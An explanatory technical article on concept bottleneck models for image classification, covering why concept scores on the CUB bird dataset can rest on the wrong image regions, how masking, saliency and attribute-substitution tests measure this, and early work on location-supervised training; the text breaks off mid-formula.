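# Training concept predictors to use the right image evidence in concept bottleneck models

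## How a concept score can rest on the wrong evidence

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) classifies in two steps. It first scores a list of concepts that people have named beforehand, such as "black tail" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the label, such as the species of a bird, from those scores alone. The idea goes back to at least 2009, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave it its present form and tried it on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying birds.

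A radiologist can look at the concept scores to see why the model graded a knee as severe. If the "bone spur" in the picture turns out to be an artefact, she can correct that one score and see how the grade changes. Both uses assume that the "bone spur" score comes from the bone spur. But a bird's "black tail" score can be right on nearly every test image and still come from the head, from the black wings that usually go with a black tail, or from the species' overall look.

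### The model and its training

Each image x has k concept labels, c₁ to cₖ (each 0 or 1), and a class label y. The concept predictor g turns x into k concept scores, and the label predictor f turns those scores into a class label, so the whole model is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a CBM by resizing one layer to k units and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict one concept. In their bird model, g is a large pretrained image network and f is a single linear layer.

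Training therefore uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the concept labels, and the label loss measures how far the final prediction is from the true class. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them.

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concept labels. The label predictor meets predicted scores only at test time.
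- Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f on the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the summed concept losses. The label's gradient then flows back through the scores into g, and the weight λ sets how much the concept labels count against it.

On the bird images, the joint model with λ at 0.01 misidentified 19.9% of the test set, compared with about 24% for the other two bottleneck methods and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Average concept error was about 3% for all three bottleneck methods. Koh and colleagues took low concept error as a sign that the model's concepts align with the human ones. They added in a footnote that a model that had learned spurious correlations could score just as well on a skewed validation set, and most of the problems found later are of this kind.

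### The bird dataset and its two kinds of concept label

Much of the evidence about CBMs comes from one set of photographs, the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues describe it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 images of 200 bird species. Crowd workers described each bird under 28 headings, such as belly colour or beak shape, divided into 312 yes-or-no attributes. Other workers, five per image, marked the pixel position of 15 body parts and whether each part was visible, and the dataset records the median position. These part keypoints make CUB especially useful here because researchers can use them to check whether a beak score is based on the beak.

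The attribute labels are much rougher. Each came from a single worker who was not a birdwatcher, and workers could disagree about whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow images had the attribute "black wings", every crow image received it. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. Most later work on CBMs uses this version.

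The vote produces class-level labels, which are concept labels that are the same for every image of a class. The knee X-rays instead have instance-level labels, which annotators give separately for each image. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, explain the difference with playing cards. If the task is to name a single card, every picture of the two of hearts can share the concepts "two" and "hearts". But many different sets of cards make a straight flush, so if the task is to name a poker hand, each image needs its own labels.

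Birds fall in between. Male and female mallards look quite different, yet class-level labels give them the same concepts. The labels also don't account for what is visible in each photo, so a bird whose tail is hidden behind a branch is still labeled as having a black tail if its species has one. CUB records which parts are visible, but Koh and colleagues used that information only when they simulated human corrections at test time. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) report that the vote and the original annotations disagree on roughly one image–concept pair in five.

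### Why the loss does not favour the right evidence

Take the single concept "black tail". Let cᵢ be its label on training image i and pᵢ the model's score. The usual concept loss is binary cross-entropy:

L = −Σᵢ [cᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

L depends on the image only through pᵢ. If one concept predictor computes its scores from the tail and another from the markings on the bird's head, but their scores match on every training image, then L is the same for both. Their concept accuracy on new photographs of the same species will probably be similar too. Which predictor training produces depends on other factors, such as which body part is larger in the picture or easier to detect from the pretrained features.

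With class-level labels, a predictor that uses the wrong evidence can get a lower loss than one that uses the right evidence. Suppose a species always has a black tail, but the tail is out of sight in a training image. The label for "black tail" is still 1. A predictor that depends on the tail has no evidence to use, and if it returns 0.5, its loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. A predictor that recognises the species from the bird's head returns 0.99, and its loss is about 0.01. Every such image trains the predictor to rely less on the tail. In the extreme case, described by Saralajew and colleagues, a model that recognises the species and looks up its list of concepts gets 100% concept accuracy under class-level labels without checking a single attribute in the image.

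Concept labels reduce reliance on some of the wrong evidence, such as the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. On the shuffled backgrounds, the ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds. The CBMs also did much worse than on the original photographs, but their error was lower, at 48–50%. Koh and colleagues attribute this to each concept occurring in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background a weaker predictor of a concept than of a species. Concept labels don't give the same protection against using a bird's head as evidence for a tail concept, because the head and tail appear together.

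"Wrong evidence" covers three different faults, and it helps to ask what sort of picture would expose each.

A score may depend on the wrong region. Repaint the bird's head, leave the tail alone, and the "black tail" score moves.

A predictor for "black tail" may instead track a co-occurring concept, such as black wings. A bird with black wings and a white tail would reveal this, but the training set may contain no such bird. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error of such a predictor. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and s different facts about them (such as "the wings are black") each predict the target concept with an error of at most α. Suppose also that each fact holds in at least a share β of images. Then some predictor that uses only those other concepts, and none of the target concept's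 own evidence, has an error of at most α + (1 − β)ˢ. The second term is the chance that none of the s facts holds, if they occur independently. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and s = 10, the bound is about 8%.

A concept score may also track the class instead of the concept. Images of atypical members of a species can reveal this. For example, if adults of a species have black tails but juveniles have brown ones, a predictor that tracks species may still give a juvenile a high score for "black tail". This fault can occur even when the score depends on the right region of the image. If only one species in the training set has a deeply forked tail, and that tail is black, a predictor can score "black tail" from the tail's shape instead of its color.

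### The saliency maps of 2021

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) first drew wide attention to the problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They trained CBMs on Koh and colleagues' two datasets and made saliency maps for individual concepts, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to an output, as estimated from the network's gradients. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the entire bird. None of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg color", and the maps for "bill shape" similarly missed the bill. All of these were training images on which the models had predicted the concept correctly.

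The result held for both joint and independent training. In independent training, the label loss is not used to train the concept predictor, so its gradient cannot fully explain the result. This suggests that the concept loss and the labels it uses are at least partly responsible.

The maps are fairly weak evidence. The paper shows a handful of images and doesn't count how many concepts fail. Saliency methods also have problems, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing ones might be poorly suited to CBMs. A map spread over the whole bird could mean that the score depends on the whole bird or that the method is noisy. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing the image and checking whether the score changes.

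Follow-up work supports the finding for CUB but limits how widely it applies. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) used a different saliency method and again found relevance spread over the bird, with the eyes standing out most often. The maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" were nearly identical. On average, a map's peak was around 100 pixels from the right body part, in images 299 pixels wide.

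A year later, Furby and colleagues tested whether the dataset caused the problem by training unmodified CBMs on synthetic pictures of three playing cards. When the cards varied freely and each image had its own labels, 70–80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the correct card. They then restricted the deck so that each type of hand always contained the same three cards. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but for most concepts the relevance no longer fell on the correct card. For example, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the model could not learn which pixels belonged to which card.

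The same pattern appeared more weakly in chest X-rays. With instance-level labels the maps differed between concepts, while with class-level labels they all highlighted much the same area. Even with instance-level labels, less than 40% of the relevance fell inside the regions that radiologists had outlined. An ordinary CBM can evidently learn to use the right evidence if the labels are accurate and the concepts appear in enough different combinations. However, playing cards are a very easy test of this, and CUB with class-level labels meets neither condition.

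### Locality and leakage

Two criticisms of CBMs are easily confused. The first is about which parts of the image a concept score depends on. Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as a minimal set of input features, here pixels, that fully determines whether the concept is present. Locality holds when the score depends only on that region. For a concept such as overall size, the region may be the whole image, in which case any score satisfies locality.

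A concept score leaks when it carries information about the class label beyond what the named concept expresses. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines this using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true concept label, Ĉ the model's version of it and Y the class. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). A related fault, inter-concept leakage, occurs when Ĉ reveals more about some other concept than C does. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a pair of scores to measure the two kinds of leakage.

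Margeloiu and colleagues also found leakage in a separate experiment, where they trained knee X-ray models with only one concept in the bottleneck. A label predictor that received the true value of that concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, on a grade that runs from 0 to 3. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. A single score supposedly about one feature of the knee therefore carried most of the model's information about the grade. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), Mahinpei and colleagues later found leakage in sequential training too. It arises because the label predictor receives continuous scores, and small differences, such as between 0.91 and 0.97, can encode a lot of information.

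Leakage and poor locality can occur separately. If a "black tail" score is always exactly 0 or 1, always matches the class-level label, and is computed entirely from the bird's head, it leaks nothing because it carries no information beyond the label, but it fails locality completely. A score that depends only on tail pixels is local, but it still leaks if it varies with the fine shape of the feathers in a way that reveals the species.

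The difference between these faults matters because a method can fix one without fixing the other, and a fault may not be worth fixing at all. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign because, when the list of concepts is too short to determine the label, the model has to get the missing information from somewhere. This is a reasonable defence of scores that carry extra information. It is a much weaker defence of a tail score that comes from the bird's head, because a person who checks the tail to correct the score is relying on evidence the model never used.

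### Where a remedy can act

Training can be changed in four places.

The most direct fix is to change the loss. L depends only on the scores, so one can add a term for where in the image a score arose or how strongly two concepts' scores correlate. The two predictors in the tail example would then have different losses. This usually requires extra information, because a person or another model has to supply the correct location.

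A second option is to restrict what reaches the concept head, the last layers that turn image features into one concept's score. If no information from the bird's head reaches these layers, the score cannot depend on it. This is difficult in a deep network because a feature's receptive field (the area of the image that can influence it) often covers most of the picture. A feature at the tail's position may therefore already contain information about the rest of the bird.

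Another option is to change the data and labels instead of the model, as Furby and colleagues did with their cards. When each image has its own labels, training no longer rewards the model for guessing at parts that the image doesn't show. More varied combinations of concepts reduce the correlations between them.

The last place a designer can intervene is between the concept scores and the label predictor. The designer can round each score to 0 or 1, or add a side channel, a separate path from the image to the label, to carry information the concepts lack so that the scores don't have to. These changes mainly affect leakage. In sequential or independent training, the concept predictor g learns only from the concept labels, so downstream changes can't alter which pixels it uses. They could affect the evidence only in joint training, where the gradient from the label loss reaches g.

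Saralajew and colleagues limited each concept score to a small patch of the image and found that, with class-level labels, the best patch for wing and tail concepts was often on the bird's head.

### A bird with a hidden tail

A useful test for all of these remedies is an image of a bird whose tail is hidden behind a branch but whose species always has a black tail. What should the "black tail" score be?

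A score near 1 is correct for the bird, and an ornithologist who had recognised the species would give the same answer. But the model is supposed to predict the species from the concepts, and here it would be inferring the concept from the species. Anyone who took the score as a reason for the prediction would be misled.

When a bird's black tail is hidden, a score near 0 is defensible if the concept means "a black tail is visible in this picture". But if the label predictor was trained on class-level labels, a 0 counts as evidence against the right species. Koh and colleagues in effect used both conventions. They labeled the concept 1 for such an image in training, but set every concept that was not visible to 0 in their simulated corrections.

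If the concept is about the bird and the score may use only the tail, an intermediate score seems best when the tail is hidden. The score should fall back to the overall frequency of black tails. Several lines of work aim at something like this. Probabilistic CBMs attach an uncertainty to each concept, and that uncertainty rises when the relevant part is obscured, according to the summary in *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026). Yet when Raman and colleagues masked the relevant parts of CUB birds, such a model's concept predictions barely changed. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a different training loss and shows examples in which a model trained with it becomes highly uncertain about a blocked concept while other models stay confident. Labels can express uncertainty too. For *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI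 Systems* (2023), people re-annotated part of CUB with nearly 5,000 graded judgements.

The model could also give a label without a concept-based explanation. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (2022) describes a model that does this when its concept predictions are too uncertain. It bypasses the label predictor and takes the label from elsewhere in the network, so the user still gets a species, but no concepts that explain it.

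Standard scoring on CUB counts only the first answer as correct. The class-level label is 1, so a model that lowers its score below one half because the tail is missing loses concept accuracy on that image. We should therefore expect a remedy that works to reduce measured concept accuracy somewhat.

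## How the evidence behind a concept score is tested

Concept accuracy cannot distinguish a predictor that uses the tail from one that recognises the species, so researchers have built other tests. A removal test hides the tail in thousands of photographs and uses the average change in the "black tail" score to measure how much the scores depend on the tail. A map-based test leaves the photograph unchanged and checks whether the positions that contributed most to a score lie on the right body part. A substitution test changes the attribute itself, for example by giving a blue jay a yellow crown, and checks whether the concept scores change to match.

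### Where the map peaks

A concept map is a grid showing how strongly each image position supports a concept. Some models compute this map as a step in scoring the concept. An ordinary CBM averages its features over the whole image before scoring concepts, so researchers have to reconstruct a map afterwards with an attribution method. They often use Grad-CAM, which weights the network's last feature maps by the gradient of the score.

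Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned these maps into a benchmark on CUB. For each image x that contains concept j, they stretch the concept map to the size of the image, find its highest point and draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around it. Call this box rⱼ(x), and call the annotated location of the part tⱼ(x). The concept passes on that image if the part lies inside the box. The concept trustworthiness score S is the pass rate, averaged over images and then over concepts:

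S = (1/k) Σⱼ (1/|Iⱼ|) Σ_{x ∈ Iⱼ} 1[tⱼ(x) ⊆ rⱼ(x)]

Here k is the number of concepts, Iⱼ is the set of images that contain concept j, and 1[·] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. CUB marks each part with a single keypoint, so the peak must fall within 45 pixels of the keypoint in each direction. Huang and colleagues score only concepts that belong to a body part, and they crop each photograph to the bird so that a small bird's parts don't all fit in one box.

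Ordinary CBMs were tested with eight pretrained networks. On a scale of 0 to 100, their trustworthiness scores were 18.9 to 26.2 with the five convolutional networks and 11.7 to 13.7 with the three vision transformers. Species accuracy did not reflect these low scores, and the CBM with the lowest score had the highest species accuracy of the eight, at 81.5%.

Other kinds of CBM mostly scored higher on the convolutional networks. On the transformers, their largest gain was less than five points, and some scored slightly lower. Hard CBMs, which pass each concept on as 0 or 1, scored 10.4 to 28.1. Label-free CBMs, which use concept labels from a pretrained vision-language model instead of human ones, scored 12.0 to 32.3. Post-hoc CBMs, which add a concept layer to a network that is already trained, had the widest range, from 10.7 to 46.4.

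If the cropped image is 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for these networks, the box covers 16% of it, so a peak at a random position would pass at most 16% of the time. Ordinary CBMs built on transformers do no better than that. Their concept scores may have nothing to do with the named parts, or the attribution method may work badly on transformers. Huang and colleagues used a variant called Grad-CAM++ because it gave the existing CBMs their best results, so they did not choose a method that would make the baselines look bad.

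Pointing accuracy is a similar but stricter measure. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) divides each image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and computes the share of image–part pairs in which the map's highest-valued patch lies within one patch of the keypoint. The target area is 9 of 1,024 patches, less than 1% of the image. A pointing accuracy of 50% is therefore much harder to reach than a trustworthiness score of 50, so the two scores should not be listed in the same column of a table.

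Saralajew and colleagues instead scale the tolerance to the bird's size. The peak must lie no farther from the part than 15% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box, and they count only images in which the part is visible and the model has predicted the concept. They also test whether the peak is closer to the correct part, such as a black tail, than to another part with the same attribute, such as a black wing. A random guess would be correct about half the time.

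Keypoint distance is the distance from the keypoint to the map's centroid, which is the average of all positions weighted by the map's values. It uses the whole map instead of only its peak and, unlike a pass rate, distinguishes small misses from large ones. However, if a map has one bright spot on the head and another on the tail, its centroid falls somewhere on the bird's back, which the model may not be using at all.

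### Training the map that the test scores

Map-based results are harder to interpret when the training loss acts on the map. Ramachandram's model has one attention map per body part, and each concept head receives only the features selected by its part's map. Without location supervision for individual images, pointing accuracy was 8.0%. Adding a loss that pulls each map's centroid towards the part's keypoint raised accuracy to 70.4% and cut the mean keypoint distance from 4.8 patches to 0.7.

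The concept scores improved far less. Their mean AUC, the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, rose from 73.3% to 75.7%. The loss optimises keypoint distance almost directly, so the large gain in pointing accuracy mainly shows that the optimisation worked and that the maps generalise to new photographs. It is weaker evidence that the "black tail" score now depends on the tail, because the patch features come from a vision transformer, where every feature can draw on the whole image. The feature at the tail's position could describe the head without changing pointing accuracy.

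### Removing the part

Huang and colleagues also give an example in which an ordinary CBM assigns "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4%, but the Grad-CAM map peaks on the bird's underside. When they removed the head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

Raman and colleagues built a pair of measures on this idea. Let gⱼ(x) be the score for concept j, and let Mⱼ(x) be the image after painting over that concept's local region. Let Sⱼ be the set of concepts whose regions do not overlap with that of concept j. For one image,

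relevant masking = (1/k) Σⱼ |gⱼ(Mⱼ(x)) − gⱼ(x)|

irrelevant masking = (1/k) Σⱼ (1/|Sⱼ|) Σ_{m ∈ Sⱼ} |gⱼ(Mₘ(x)) − gⱼ(x)|

If a model's concept scores are grounded in the right image evidence, masking the relevant region should change them a lot, while masking an irrelevant region should change them by close to zero. The irrelevant region serves as a control, because masking any part of an image may affect the scores.

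CUB gives the location of each part but not its outline, so Raman and colleagues blacked out the pixels within a radius of 30% of the image width around the part's position, except those closer to another part. They ran the same test on COCO, which contains photographs of everyday scenes with objects such as bowls and spoons as the concepts, and on synthetic pictures with a triangle or a square at each of several fixed positions. They tested ordinary CBMs, label-free CBMs, probabilistic CBMs and concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number.

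| Images | Model | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Synthetic | Ordinary CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
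| Synthetic | Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |

On CUB, hiding the part that defines a concept changes an ordinary CBM's scores by 0.113, hardly more than the 0.107 change from hiding another part. An ordinary CBM does well on the same test with synthetic pictures, where the shapes vary independently, so the rest of the picture gives no evidence about a hidden shape. Hiding the relevant shape changes the scores by 0.5 on average, as expected if the model can only guess, and hiding another shape barely changes them.

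The masking results give little support to Raman and colleagues' view that CEMs and probabilistic CBMs are promising for locality. On CUB, masking any region hardly changes either model's scores. On the synthetic pictures, masking the wrong shape changes their scores almost as much as masking the right one. The probabilistic CBM has the best ratio on COCO, three to one, but hiding the object changes its score by only 0.024.

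The absolute sizes of these drops need careful interpretation because Raman and colleagues average over all concepts, including those absent from the image, and a score already near zero has little room to fall. Saralajew and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only concepts that are present. They blur the relevant part and subtract the drop caused by a random mask or by a mask over an unrelated part. For a CEM on CUB, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by 0.034, only 0.017 more than a random mask did and 0.003 more than masking an unrelated part. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model was using the blurred region to identify the bird even though the score for the concept in that region barely changed.

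Label-free CBMs behave similarly. Saralajew and colleagues cite a deletion test from *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) in which the concept scores kept 87–90% of their value after the concept's region was removed. In the same work, Grad-CAM maps for these models often highlighted irrelevant regions or several body parts at once.

The usual objection to removal tests is that a bird with a black disc over its tail looks like nothing in the training set, so the network's response may be arbitrary. For colour concepts, the network might also score the disc as a black tail. Raman and colleagues repeated the CUB test, filling the masked area with the average training image instead, and again found no difference between masking relevant and irrelevant parts. They also gradually enlarged the mask over the tail, and even large masks left most of the confident tail predictions unchanged.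 Unfamiliar images might explain erratic scores, but they are a less natural explanation for scores that stay the same.

Redundancy is a more serious limitation. If either the head or the tail alone is enough for a high "black tail" score, hiding one of them barely changes the score. A small drop when the tail is hidden therefore shows that the rest of the image is enough for a high score, but not that the model ignores the tail.

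### A map on the tail and a score from the whole bird

A model can pass a map-based test and fail a removal test, even if the map is perfectly accurate. For example, suppose a CBM divides the image into a grid, and each position adds an amount to a total z that depends only on the pixels at that position. The model then turns z into a score with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

In one photograph, the position on the tail adds 0.6 to the "black tail" total. Twenty other positions on the bird add 0.2 each, and a constant subtracts 1.6. The total is 0.6 + 4.0 − 1.6 = 3.0, which gives a score of 0.95. The map peaks on the tail, at three times the value anywhere else, so the concept passes the trustworthiness test and counts as a hit for pointing accuracy.

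Hiding the tail lowers the total to 2.4 and the score to 0.92. If the head covers five of the other positions, hiding the head instead lowers the total by 1.0 and the score to 0.88, about twice the drop in score. If the tail is painted white, so that its position subtracts 0.6 instead of adding it, the total is 1.8 and the model still predicts a black tail with a score of 0.86.

The map correctly identified the most important position, but the test ignored the rest of the map, including the twenty weaker contributions that together decided the score. In a real network, the tail's pixels can matter even less to the score, because the feature at the tail's position has a receptive field larger than the tail, so hiding those pixels would not remove all of its 0.6 contribution.

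### Changing everything except the part

One can also leave the relevant region untouched and alter the rest. Raman and colleagues call their measure of this locality leakage, although it has nothing to do with leakage of label information. It is the largest change in the score that any alteration outside the concept's local region can produce:

locality leakage = (1/k) Σⱼ max_{x′} |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|

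where x′ must match x at every pixel inside the local region of concept j. They search for the worst x′ by following the network's gradient, step by step, and resetting the protected pixels each time.

On the synthetic pictures, the ordinary CBM had a locality leakage of 1.000, the maximum, meaning the search could always turn a confident "triangle" into a confident "not a triangle" without altering the triangle. The CEM scored 0.724 and the probabilistic CBM 0.635. When the search penalised large alterations, it still found slightly changed pictures with a leakage near 1.

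The ordinary CBM did best of the three models in the masking test on the same kind of pictures, but it does worst in the adversarial test. This result is a failure under the strict definition of locality, but neural networks in general are easy to fool with specially designed pixel patterns, and the other shapes in these pictures carried no information that the model could have learned to use. Locality leakage therefore measures whether changes outside the region can alter a score, which matters if someone might tamper with the images. The masking test is a better guide to what determines the score in an ordinary photograph.

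Raman and colleagues also define a variant called locality intervention, which uses only real images. For each image, it finds another with the same label for concept j and the most different score. The tail itself also differs between the two photographs, so a large value may simply reflect a mistake about the tail. They used the variant mainly to compare training sets with more and fewer combinations of concepts.

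### Substituting one attribute

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) found that 72 of 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 use the bird dataset CUB. But CUB has no blue jays with yellow crowns, so researchers have to create images of them to test whether a model predicts crown colour from the crown itself or from recognising the species.

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, made 38,400 of these pictures. Each shows a CUB species with one attribute replaced, and there are 50 pictures for each of 768 species-attribute pairs. The pairs cover 33 species and 32 attributes. The attributes are mostly colours, with a few patterns and one beak shape.

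An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw a normal blue jay. To avoid this, Bader and colleagues generated two pictures at once, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. Generators of this type start from random noise and remove a little at each step, and both pictures start from the same noise. At each step, the generator predicts the noise in each picture. Where the two predictions are similar, the method replaces both with their average, and it leaves them unchanged where they differ strongly. This links the pictures closely at first, then less and less until they develop separately. The second picture steers the blue jay's crown towards yellow, and the researchers then discard that second picture.

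The researchers generated 20 ordinary pictures of each CUB species and kept the 33 species that a bird classifier recognised every time. They also kept the 45 attributes that a model trained to answer questions about images could identify reliably in CUB. For each of the 1,485 combinations of species and attribute, they generated 500 pictures, and the same question-answering model selected the 50 in which it detected the new attribute most confidently. They dropped combinations with fewer than 50 usable pictures, which left 831. Finally, people checked 40 pictures per attribute, and the researchers discarded attributes whose pictures were right less than 90% of the time, along with individual pairs that had gone wrong.

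CBMs are tested only on the 17 SUB attributes that are also among the usual 112 CUB concepts. Human checkers judged 98.9% of SUB's labels for these attributes correct. In CUB, when a class is labeled as having one of these attributes, the annotation for the individual image matches only 57.5% of the time.

The two scores for each model are the share of pictures in which it detects the new attribute and the share in which it no longer reports the old one. The table also gives concept accuracy on the ordinary CUB test set. "Graded" labels reflect how confident the annotators were.

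| Model | Training labels | Detects new attribute (%) | Drops old attribute (%) | Concept accuracy on CUB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | Class-level | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
| CBM, joint | Class-level | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| CBM, one network per concept | Class-level | 0.4 | 100.0 | 79.4 |
| CEM | Class-level | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| CBM, independent | Class-level, graded | 12.9 | 94.0 | 85.5 |
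| CBM, joint | Class-level, graded | 5.8 | 94.0 | 86.1 |
| CBM, independent | Instance-level | 32.8 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| CBM, joint | Instance-level | 27.1 | 67.1 | 86.0 |
| CBM, independent | Instance-level, graded | 11.2 | 91.6 | 82.6 |
| CBM, joint | Instance-level, graded | 6.1 | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| People | | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

Every model detects the new attribute less often than a coin toss would, as Bader and colleagues stress, but this comparison is a little unfair. A model can score near zero on new attributes simply because it rarely reports any attribute, as the CBM with one network per concept does. Adding the two scores and subtracting 100 is more informative, because a model that ignores the picture then gets about zero, however often it reports an attribute. On this measure, people reach 91 and the CEM 33, while all the other models lie between −12 and 7. The ordinary CBM with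 97% concept accuracy on CUB has essentially no ability to tell the new attribute from the one it replaced. In one example, it predicted exactly the normal species' concepts for a blue jay with a changed crown.

Instance-level labels helped very little. The independent CBM rose from −8 to 6, mostly because it predicted the old attribute less often, and it detected fewer of the new attributes than before. Better labels alone evidently don't teach a model to recognize attributes separately when the training photographs still show each species with its usual combination of attributes.

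The CEM's result is puzzling because masks barely affected the model. The tests do measure different things, since masking the crown only removes evidence, while a yellow crown conflicts with the rest of the bird. But this CEM also had much lower concept accuracy on CUB than the ordinary CBMs with the same type of labels, so the models differ in more than their design.

Bader and colleagues also tested six general vision-language models, including versions of CLIP, which many newer CBMs use to score concepts. The models had to choose one attribute from a group or "none", so guessing would pick the new attribute 9.3% of the time. They picked it for 39% to 47% of pictures, compared with 92% for people, but they also picked the old attribute for 18% to 27%, two to three times as often as guessing would. Large-scale pretraining reduces the tendency to infer an attribute from the species but does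 not remove it.

SUB's pictures do not always keep the rest of the bird the same, and for 6 of the 33 species human checkers recognised the original bird in half of the pictures or fewer. All the pictures are both generated and altered, so there is no score on generated but normal birds for comparison. Part of the failure could therefore be due to the style of the images. But the filter kept only pictures in which another model clearly detected the new attribute, which should have made the task easier.

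In *What You See Is What You Certify*, Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) tested a jointly trained CBM on FunnyBirds, a dataset of cartoon birds whose 50 classes are different combinations of five interchangeable parts. They withheld ten classes from training but kept every variant of every part in the remaining classes. On the classes used in training, the CBM identified each part correctly 94–99% of the time. On the new combinations, drawn by the same software, its accuracy was 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails.

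They then tried to trace the errors to particular parts. For two parts i and j, they measured how often the model reads part j as the variant that usually accompanies part i in training, although the picture shows a different one. They measured this again with part i hidden and subtracted the second rate from the first to get λ. If the model infers the tail from the beak, hiding the beak should reduce the mistake. With both parts in view, the CBM made this kind of error in 12–16% of cases, but λ averaged only 0.055. Much of the gap is probably because the model can still infer the usual tail from the wings and eyes when the beak is hidden.

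## Training with annotated part locations and masks

Researchers can use CUB's part keypoints to train a model as well as to test it. Location supervision adds a term to the loss that compares where a concept score arises with an annotation of where it should arise. The annotation can be a keypoint, such as the mark on a bird's tail, or a mask, which covers every pixel of a region such as a tumour. The total loss becomes

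L_total = L_concept + L_label + λ L_location

where λ sets how much location counts.

### What the location loss can act on

Location losses come in three forms, which differ in the quantity they constrain.

- **Attention weights.** Some models give each image position n a weight αₙⱼ for concept j and build the concept's score from these weights. The loss pulls the weights towards a target hₙⱼ that is high on the annotated part and zero elsewhere, for example by adding up (αₙⱼ − hₙⱼ)².
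- **Concept maps.** Other models score the concept at every position and then pool the results into one number. The loss penalises the share of the map that lies outside the permitted region.
- **Input gradients.** The gradient ∂zⱼ/∂xᵤ is the rate at which concept j's raw score zⱼ changes as pixel u changes. The penalty adds up (∂zⱼ/∂xᵤ)² over all pixels outside the permitted region, so the model needs no map of its own.

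Attention weights and concept maps are computed deep in the network, where a feature may already contain information from the whole image. The gradient penalty is computed on the input pixels, so it comes closest to the definition of locality. But a gradient describes only very small changes, so a score can be insensitive to slight changes in the head's pixels and still fall when the head is removed.

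Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced the gradient penalty for ordinary classifiers in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). The penalty adds computation to training because it contains a derivative, which gradient descent has to differentiate again. A loss on Grad-CAM maps also requires a second derivative, because Grad-CAM weights feature maps by gradients. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) describes such a loss for each abnormality in a medical image. With transformers, it treats Grad-CAM's weights as constants, which avoids the second derivative but lets training change the map only through the features.

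*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) also uses a gradient-based loss of this kind, in a CBM that predicts one of six facial expressions. Its concepts are 12 muscle movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow. The loss uses a Grad-CAM map for each movement and penalises highlighted pixels that are far from where the movement occurs. Its purpose is to improve the maps for drawing explanatory sketches. The experiments mainly test how well people understand the sketches, so they give little evidence about whether the penalty changed what the concept scores depend on.

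### The Concept Transformer

Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022) made early use of the attention loss for concepts in *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*. Their module replaces the last layer of an image classifier. On CUB, its input comes from a vision transformer, which divides the image into square patches and computes a feature vector, called a token, for each.

The module learns a vector kⱼ for every concept and computes a vector qₙ from every patch token. Their dot product measures how well patch and concept match. A softmax then turns each patch's matches into weights that add up to 1 across the concepts:

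αₙⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qₙ · kⱼ / √d)

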